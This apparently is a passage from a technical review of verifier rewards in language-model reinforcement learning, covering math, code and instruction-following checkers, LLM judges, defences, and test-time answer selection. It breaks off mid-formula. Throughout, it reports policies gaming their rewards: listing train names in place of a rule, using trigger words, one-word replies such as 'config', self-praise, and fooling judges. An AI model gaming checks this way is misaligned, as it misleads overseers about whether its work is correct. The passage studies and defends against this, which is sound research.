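*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares real verifiers, first on a fixed set of responses and then during training. Three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The simplest accepted only 78% of correct answers on the hardest of four datasets, and Math-Verify accepted 88%.

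To recover some of the correct answers that Math-Verify missed, Huang and colleagues passed the responses it rejected to a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They also fine-tuned a copy of this judge on about 20,000 examples. On the rejected responses, fine-tuning raised the judge's TPR from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. The researchers then used each setup to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows the best average score each run reached on six math benchmarks.

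| Verifier | Best average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify | 55.0% |
| Math-Verify, then the original judge | 57.3% |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6% |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed responses but gave worse results in training. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. At about iteration 450, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades. Those grades later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The score of 55.6% comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse.

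LLM judges can accept responses that contain no valid answer, and a policy trained on their verdicts can learn to produce such responses. One judge accepted many bad responses in tests designed to fool it, but the policy trained on it didn't exploit these errors. The researchers suspect that the policy was too weak to discover them. If so, a stronger policy might exploit the same judge.

### A logic checker that tested only the labels

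Rule-based checkers can have exploitable errors too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave each train the right label, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

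The researchers built a second checker that renames the trains and cars before it tests the answer. An answer that gives the rule about red cars still passes after the renaming, but one that lists the old names fails. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, one with each checker, and scored both copies with both checkers throughout training.

When the original checker supplied the reward, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the other stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed close to zero when the checker with renamed objects supplied the reward. Because the runs differed only in the checker, this is strong evidence that the original checker's specification error caused the shortcut.

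Helff and colleagues also looked for this shortcut in existing models, using 1,000 tasks in four difficulty levels.

| Model | Shortcuts, two easier levels | Shortcuts, two harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B (longer training) | 3 | 10 |
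| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Most shortcuts appeared on the harder tasks, where honest attempts rarely succeed. This fits the condition that an exploit has to earn more reward than an honest attempt. More reasoning also led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts, perhaps by giving it more chances to find them. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that named the individual cars.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models they classed as trained without it used them. This comparison of existing models is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because the researchers had to presume how the closed models were trained, and two of the three OLMo models used no shortcuts even though they went through RLVR.

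### Weak code tests that models didn't exploit

A verifier can have many false positives without the policy learning to produce more of them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python problems. In one set of runs, the reward came from the roughly three original tests for each problem, and in the other from about 100 additional tests. The two sets were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 steps.

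The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stronger tests. On new problems, models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weaker tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests hardly changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang's audit found that about half of the programs that failed were wrong.

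The errors were already there before training. Zhang examined 11 wrong outputs that the weak tests kept rewarding. Nine of them were at least as common among passing programs before training as after. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program failed the stronger tests. Some updates therefore reinforced only such programs, but their share of accepted programs still didn't grow.

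One likely reason is that each weak set of tests accepts particular mistakes on one problem, while a trigger such as "python" worked on every sum. With weak tests, the policy therefore had no single behavior to learn that would be rewarded on every problem. A wrong program that passes also gets no more reward than a correct one, so the policy gains nothing from writing wrong programs for problems it can solve.

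Two other small models gave similar results, and Gupta and Joshi report that the errors didn't grow over 800 steps either. These results don't rule out harm on particular kinds of problem. Performance on new problems with weak original tests improved 1.6 points less when the reward came from the weak tests, but Zhang found this difference only after looking at the data, and it didn't clearly recur in the other models. New exploits might also appear with larger models or longer training.

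### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign of exploitation is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on a trusted check stalls or falls. The check can be a stronger verifier or human labels on a random sample of the policy's current responses. A constant gap between reward and accuracy, as with the weak code tests, means the reward overstates accuracy, while a growing gap suggests the policy is learning to exploit an error.

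Moya and colleagues prove that the verifier's own records can't replace this check. Two tasks could have verifiers that accept exactly the same responses, even though all of those responses are right in one task and some are wrong in the other. The prompts, responses, rewards and updates would be identical in both, so a monitoring program that uses only these records would have to give the same result for both tasks. To distinguish them, it needs other information about which responses are right.

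The responses themselves can provide clues to someone who knows what a good answer looks like:

- **A sudden jump in reward.** The reward from the fine-tuned math judge surged just as it parted from GPT-4o's grades.
- **Uniform responses.** In one collapsed run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of responses had become the same short phrase.
- **A sharp change in length.** Responses can become very short if the policy stops solving the problem, but some of the collapsing arithmetic runs produced very long ones.

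These signs can also appear in healthy training, and a policy can exploit an error without showing them. With the trigger "Certainly", most of the reasoning still looked normal, and only the first word revealed the exploit. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend recording a trusted reward next to the training reward, and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one. The trusted check can fail too. In a study they cite, policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

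### Defences and what researchers tested them on

Developers can look for exploitable errors before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this by *fuzzing* the verifier, or running it on many generated inputs to find ones it wrongly accepts. The paper covers checkers for code and for structured requests to software tools. One fault it considers is when a checker runs only the tests the model can see.

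Another option is to sample responses from the untrained policy and compare the verifier's judgments of them with those of a stronger verifier. Zhang took 16 samples for each coding problem and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed additional tests. This predicted fairly well which problems would later reward bad programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives.

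Sampling can easily miss rare errors. If a trigger appears in 1% of responses and works on only one problem, 16 samples for that problem have a 15% chance of including it. If the trigger works on all 250 problems, it would appear about 40 times in the 4,000 samples (16 per problem), so the developer would be much more likely to find it.

Other defences change the verifier, the data or the training updates. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table includes defences from several of these studies and the newer method by Moya and colleagues.

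| Defence | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename objects before checking | One logic task, one 7B model | No growing gap between the two checkers |
| Use a judge that gives its verdict without written reasoning | Math, one 7B policy | Reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted reward |
| Remove fine-tuning examples that cheat | *Countdown-Code* | Models no longer inherited the cheating |
| Fine-tune a judge on responses that fooled it | One policy and one judge | Prevented eight collapses, but some new bad responses still passed |
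| Use a trusted verifier for some steps | Arithmetic with added errors | Mostly fixed plateaus, but collapse needed frequent use |
| Projected audit correction | Simple choice problems and a digit task with a 0.5B model | Fewer accepted errors and more right responses |

The math judge in the second row was xVerify, with 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to exploit because it writes no reasoning that a response could influence. They recommend this kind of judge for the second check when rules alone reject too many correct answers.

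If a trusted verifier takes too many resources to use at every step, a developer can alternate it with one that takes fewer. In the arithmetic experiments, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when they used the trusted verifier once every 10 steps. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers, because both verifiers rewarded such responses. The less demanding verifier then accepted everything, and the policy learned mainly from the trusted one.

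*Projected audit correction*, the method by Moya and colleagues, needs trusted labels for only some of the accepted responses. At each update, it works in four steps:

1. Check whether a sample of the accepted responses is really right.
2. Calculate the change to the model that would make the wrong ones less likely.
3. Remove the part of this change that would affect how fast the total acceptance rate grows.
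4. Add what remains to the ordinary update.

The correction is −λP∇p_H, where p_H is the probability of an accepted error, ∇p_H is the change that would increase it fastest, P performs the third step and λ sets the strength. Because the correction doesn't change the total acceptance rate, any probability that accepted errors lose goes to right responses. Without the third step, the correction could also make right responses less likely, as happened at first in one of the simple choice problems.

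In the language-model test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted and 40% responses that it rejected. They then trained the model using GRPO, with and without the correction.

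| Training | Right responses on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With correction, checking a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |
| With correction, checking all accepted responses | 97.2% |

With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, although almost all of them were wrong, so the reward didn't reveal the problem. The correction worked well even with a quarter of the labels, but the test conditions were favourable. The exploit was common from the start, so the audits found plenty of examples, and the labels were always correct. If an exploit is rare or some labels are wrong, the estimated correction may be too weak or point in the wrong direction. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a right response, but most math checkers sometimes do.

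## Training models to follow instructions with verifier rewards

A policy rewarded for meeting constraints can get its reward without answering the user's request, because any sufficiently short reply satisfies a word limit. In math, the policy gets its reward only by stating the right answer or exploiting a flaw in the checker.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin and colleagues call their recipe for training on code-checked constraints IF-RLVR. It has four steps:

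1. Take a request from an existing fine-tuning dataset, such as a request for a recipe.
2. Add one or more constraints that code can check, avoiding combinations that contradict each other. The released training set has about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each.
3. Sample 16 responses to each prompt and run every constraint's Python function on them.
4. Add up the verdicts for each response and train on the totals with GRPO.

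If all constraints have equal weight, the reward is the share of them that the response meets. The constraints come from IFEval's 25 templates and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new ones. The model therefore trains on the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests, but on none of those in IFBench, which tests it on unseen constraints.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
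|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8% | – | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2% | – | 54.1% |

The models also improved on constraints they had not seen in training, gaining 15 to 28 points on IFBench. The last two models had no earlier training in following instructions and reasoned before answering, which the researchers think helped them with unseen constraints.

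Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench never uses more than two. The model did worse when the training prompts had limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts had limits of 1 to 20 than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the matching range.

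Models also trained on conversations in which they had to rewrite an earlier answer to meet a new constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 54.8% on IFBench after training on a mix of these conversations and ordinary prompts, compared with 45.9% after training on ordinary prompts alone.

The same checkers can supply preference pairs for DPO, but GRPO worked better on the same prompts. Starting from the Tülu 3 model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench the difference was only 1.3 points. Preference pairs are also hard to build for complex prompts, because each pair needs a response that meets every constraint. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were for prompts with only one constraint and 2% were for prompts with five.

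### Better compliance, worse answers

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that their trained models sometimes met the constraints but ignored the request. Given a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, with instructions to use certain keywords, bold sections and at least 972 words, one model repeated the keywords in bold over and over. After training, the Tülu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

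Yoon and colleagues measured this effect in five setups: Tülu 3 8B, and two small Qwen3 models, each of the two with and without reasoning. On average, IF-RLVR raised the share of IFBench prompts for which the model met every constraint from 26.98% to 44.93%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a 1-to-10 scale. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality by how well each response answered the request, leaving aside the constraints.

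On prompts where only the trained model met the constraints, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model already met the constraints before training. One of these prompts asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. Before IF-RLVR, the model gave a sound explanation that met the constraint, but afterwards its whole answer was "config".

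Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs they compared, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's training included other tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint rewards.

On IFBench, frontier models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. Every model answered the requests well without the constraints, and adding them lowered quality most in the models with the highest constraint scores. IFBench's score doesn't reflect this drop in quality, yet the evaluation platform Artificial Analysis uses that score as its only measure of instruction following.

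### Putting the request back into the reward

One remedy is to also reward the quality of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model, which scored every response that had earned some reward for following its constraints. These responses gained 1 point if they scored above 7 and lost half a point otherwise.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
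| Constraint reward only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| With the reward model | 86.1% | 30.0% | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the damage to chat quality, but about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared too.

To discourage the policy from exploiting the code's checks, *IFDecorator*, a 2025 method by Guo, Liang and colleagues, also has a language model check whether the response fulfils the intent of the instruction. It includes trap instructions that invite a shortcut, which help developers detect whether the policy is exploiting the checks. The intent check adds another model to the training run, and that model can also make errors that the policy can exploit.

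CALIF, the method that Yoon and colleagues propose, needs no second model. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response, so a good response needs high values for the first two. The first term is high if the response meets the constraints, which the code checks. IF-RLVR leaves out the second term, which is high if the response is a likely answer to the request alone.

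A frozen copy of the starting model can estimate the second term. For each response, CALIF calculates ℓ, the average log-probability this copy assigns to the response's tokens given only the request. Rewarding high ℓ directly failed because repetitive text is easy to predict. The trained policy wrote responses that were full of repeated phrases and more than three times as long as before.

CALIF therefore gives a bonus only when ℓ is in a middle range. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The ℓ of the first answer is the lower bound, and the ℓ of the second is the upper bound. A response that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1 if its ℓ lies between the bounds. It gets no reward at all if its ℓ is above the upper bound. The table shows invented responses to a request for an explanation in which every sentence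 must end with an emoji. The bounds in this example are −1.5 and −0.8.

| Response | ℓ | Constraint reward | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vague sentence with an emoji | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full explanation with emojis | −1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Full explanation without emojis | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One sentence repeated 50 times, with emojis | −0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter when every response in a group meets the constraints. The rewards then differ only by the bonus, and because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the resulting advantages are as large as those from a bigger difference in reward.

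The table compares versions of the method on Qwen3-1.7B. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training | Constraints met | Answer quality | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct reward for high ℓ | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
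| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five setups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and kept quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of IF-RLVR's, but some of IF-RLVR's gain came from responses like "config". A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. With a penalty strong enough to preserve quality, Qwen3-1.7B met only 23.0% of the constraints.

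On three other benchmarks, which use rubrics to judge a wider range of requirements, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons and IF-RLVR did so in 14. CALIF also did better on most measures than a bonus from an LLM judge, although a strong judge led to slightly higher quality ratings. CALIF assumes that the starting model already answers requests well. It rewards answers that are about as likely as that model's own, so it is better suited to preserving quality than to improving it.

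### Rewarding what each section says

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) instead includes the answer's content in the constraints. Each prompt is a request for a document on a topic, usually with an outline, and sets requirements for particular sections. For example, one section might have to explain where a championship began, use the word "tournament" three times and be in German. Code checks the last two requirements, and an LLM judge checks the first against the text of that section.

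To compare this with ordinary constraint rewards, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on each kind of data. In the IFTrain run, a response received full reward if it met every constraint and almost none otherwise.

| Step | Median length, IFTrain | IFTrain responses under 30 words with high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 words | – |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

By step 180, a typical IFTrain response earned the maximum reward. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and earned full reward. Training on LIFT's documents produced no short responses with high rewards, and the median response length stayed between 389 and 534 words.

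Longer documents need longer answers, so the lengths alone don't show that the content reward made the difference. A third run provides a better comparison because it still rewarded content but used LIFT prompts without outlines, which are more like IFTrain's. Its responses didn't shrink either. The topics still differed, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the content reward made the difference.

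| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT's own benchmark | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each kind of training mainly improved the benchmark that resembled it. The large gain on LIFT's own benchmark is also hard to interpret, because the method that scores the benchmark also supplied the training reward. On the last two benchmarks, which resemble neither training set, LIFT beat IFTrain by 2.7 and 1.1 points.

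The content reward is also less strict than Goldstein and colleagues describe. They write that a response with the right formatting but no real content earns almost nothing, but their formula gives 10% of the reward for following the outline and divides the other 90% among all other constraints, including keyword counts. If half of those constraints concern content, a response that follows the outline and meets only the other half could earn 55% of the reward.

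The judge is lenient too. On 305 examples labelled by people, it accepted 97% of the good ones and 58% of the bad ones, for a J of 0.40. When it was given the whole document instead of only the section a constraint applied to, it accepted 87% of the bad ones and J fell to 0.11.

### Whether to reward soft constraints

Content requirements are soft constraints, and judging them introduces the judge's errors. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Precision over Diversity* that these errors can outweigh the benefit of more varied training. They had experts label 200 responses and measured how many of the violations different verifiers caught.

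| Verifier | Hard constraints, all at once | Soft constraints, all at once | Soft constraints, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 81.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.1% | 33.1% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6% | 20.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.2% | 12.3% | 39.3% |

Qwen3-32B missed 79% of soft-constraint violations (its false-positive rate) when it read all the constraints together. Judging them one at a time reduced the rate to 45%.

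The researchers then trained four models on VerIF's dataset, using only its hard constraints, only its soft ones or both. Qwen3-32B judged the soft constraints, and a response earned a reward only if it met every constraint. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours models trained on them. The table therefore also gives the average for the other two, CFBench and FollowBench, calculated from the paper's scores.

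| Model | All five: hard | All five: soft | All five: mixed | Other two: hard | Other two: soft | Other two: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 59.0 | 57.9 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 38.1 | 39.3 |

Training on hard constraints alone gave every model a higher overall average than training on soft ones alone, with less than a quarter of the data. Mixed data had a higher overall average than hard constraints alone for two of the four models, although the paper's abstract says that hard constraints consistently beat mixed data. On the two benchmarks with soft constraints, mixed data scored higher for two models and about the same for the other two.

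Peng and colleagues, who built the dataset, had found a clear benefit from adding a judge to the code checks. Their judge was QwQ-32B, which caught more violations than Qwen3-32B in the test above, and their reward gave half credit when only one kind of constraint passed. They also trained a different model, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

To test whether the judge's errors explain the weakness of soft constraints, Zeng and colleagues added false positives to the code's verdicts by giving some responses full reward at random. A share of up to 10% did no harm, but scores fell as the share grew. At similar error rates, models trained on hard, soft and mixed constraints had nearly the same IFEval scores. This suggests that the accuracy of the verdicts matters more than the type of constraint, although a real judge's errors aren't random.

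The researchers' best models were still trained with some soft constraints. Their method first removes prompts for which no response earns a reward in a short trial run, then keeps at most one soft constraint per prompt. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.8, compared with 57.3 on the original mixed data and 62.7 when only the unsolved prompts were removed. The method also cut the time per training step for the 32-billion-parameter model by 58%. The paper attributes the improvement to cleaner rewards, but GRPO also learns nothing from prompts that never earn a reward, so removing them would help even if every verdict were right.

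One comparison in the paper is misleading. It reports that IF-RLVR lowered accuracy on GSM8K's math problems from 92.1% to 15.3%, while the new method preserved it. The 15.3% comes from the base model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained without earlier instruction tuning. Their instruction-tuned Tülu 3 model lost only about one point.

### When rubrics and checklists work

Other studies improved models with rewards from LLM judges. They differ from Zeng and colleagues' experiment mainly in how they prepare the criteria and the judge.

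In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model on expert examples to write a rubric for each prompt, and another on human verdicts to judge responses against the criteria. They also added criteria to prevent exploitation, because policies had learned to fool the judge by including long evaluations of their own answers. Training with this verifier raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 points on their benchmark, which has 1,645 prompts and rubrics written by experts.

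*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a judge and code to score responses against checklists. It generates a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and adds a small program for items that code can check. It then ranks the responses by score to make preference pairs. Training on these pairs improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three benchmarks by a relative 5.4% to 6.9%, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results.

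Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with IFEval's constraints, using an LLM judge instead of code and rewarding the model with the share of checklist items that the judge accepted. After 500 steps, the model's IFEval score had risen from 73.9% to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and to 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter one. With code rewards, the model reached 88.9%.

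In shorter runs of 200 steps, they varied who wrote the checklist.

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| The true constraints | 85.9% | 86.6% |

With the smaller judge, a better checklist raised the score by up to 11 points. Switching to the larger judge raised it by less than that, whichever checklist was used. When the untrained policy was the judge, the model didn't improve at all, even with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

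Checklists help partly because judges are better at narrow questions. The 20-billion-parameter judge had a J of 0.14 when it gave one verdict on the whole response and 0.59 when it judged single constraints. Averaging the verdicts also reduces noise. The variance of one yes-or-no verdict is at most 0.25, and the variance of the average of K independent verdicts is at most 0.25/K, which is 0.05 for five items. But averaging also gives incomplete responses partial credit.

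These results are consistent with the case for accurate rewards. Code could check all the constraints in Dash and colleagues' experiment, and it still gave the best score. The experiment shows that a judge can provide most of the benefit of code, but it doesn't show that soft constraints add anything. The evidence for soft constraints comes from the other two studies, which used a judge trained on human verdicts or added code wherever possible.

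### How policies exploit a judge

A judge that is accurate before training can still have a bias that a policy learns to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added such biases on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on VerIF's instructions and on medical questions, with a judge's score as the reward. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, a blessing or self-praise.

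The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows when this began on VerIF's instructions and how the trained models did on IFBench.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began | IFBench after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3% |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3% |
| Praise for itself | Step 478 | 23.7% |

The model scored 31.7% before training, so all three biases made it worse at following instructions. Exploitation began sooner when the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones early in training. In those cases, the policy learned the feature along with good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so it took longer to spread, but it did the most damage.

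These experiments used a large bonus and simple biases. Mahmoud and colleagues studied a judge's natural errors by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
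| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy was therefore mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. Larger 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies showed the same rise on medical questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

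The errors fell into three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Partly met criteria.** The criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the response gives only the drug.
- **Unstated content.** The response never makes the required point, but the judge infers it from the context.
- **Loose matches.** The response mentions the right topic without making the specific claim.

Both judges made these kinds of error in similar proportions, though the weaker judge made about seven times as many errors. A developer could prevent some errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria, so that the judge checks the drug and the dose separately.

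Checking every criterion with three strong judges is expensive, so the researchers also tested a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without having it in the prompt. The signal's trend closely followed the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of when they did. The weaker judge's reward kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training.

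### What a rubric leaves out

A better judge can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. In the medical run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's responses as more complete, but worse in every other respect.

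| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they met fell slightly. Responses became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

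The researchers didn't test whether different rubrics would prevent this, but they suggest giving faults more weight, adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubric as the policy changes. LIFT's results point to the opposite problem, that a policy can leave out the content when constraints cover only form.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing a random part of the rubric at every training step and scoring all responses to a prompt on the remaining criteria. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a fixed template that satisfies the full rubric. But if every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, the rewards still favour roughly the same responses on average as the full rubric. Dropping criteria may make a template harder to learn, but it can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

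## Selecting one response from many at test time

Developers can also use a verifier after training, to choose which of several responses a user sees. A user's math question comes without a reference answer, so the verifier has to judge the solution itself. Code can still check the hard constraints in an instruction.

### Four selection rules

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem whose right answer is 15. A verifier gives each solution a score from 0 to 1 and accepts it if the score is at least 0.5.

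| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The four common rules can disagree on these solutions:

- **Majority vote** returns the most common answer, 12, and needs no verifier.
- **Weighted vote** adds up the scores for each answer and returns 15.
- **Any accepted response** picks at random from the four accepted solutions, so it returns 15 three times in four.
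- **Highest score** returns 18.

In this example, only the weighted vote is certain to select the right answer, but other rules would do better with other scores. If the right answer were 18, only choosing the highest-scoring response would be certain to find it.

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for letters or essays. It also has the same problems as matching math answers. In the earlier coin example, five responses answered one half and three answered one third. If three of the five wrote "1/2", two wrote "0.5", and the program treats these as different answers, the wrong answer ties for first place with three votes.

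As the number of samples grows, majority voting converges on the answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. Iyengar shows that on 128 problems from MATH, majority voting over samples from Llama-3-8B stayed near 43%, while *coverage*, the probability that at least one sample is right, reached 98%. For about half of the problems, the model had produced a right answer that the vote didn't select.

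*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a good verifier can find such answers even when they are rare. But a single overrated solution can also win, like the 18 in the table. A weighted vote partly protects against this, because a wrong answer can win only if several solutions reach it or the other answers have low totals. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that, with the same amount of computation, voting combined with small verifiers that only output a score matches or beats verifiers that write out their reasoning.

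Developers can train a verifier to choose among responses. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a copy of a small Qwen model to produce the reasoning when given both the question and the answer. A solution scores highly if its reasoning is likely given the answer it reached. Korman tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined into a formula that reaches a target. Selecting by score was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting. The gap may be larger than on ordinary math problems, because different formulas can be right and would split the vote. In practice, Countdown doesn't need a trained verifier, because simple code can check whether a formula reaches the target.

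### How success levels off

The chance that the any-accepted rule returns a right response depends on three numbers: the solve rate p, the verifier's TPR and its FPR. For a single sample, let a be the chance that it is right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted:

- a = TPR × p
- s = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. An accepted sample is right with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision on this prompt. Picking one at random doesn't change that probability, however many there are to choose from. Multiplying the two gives:

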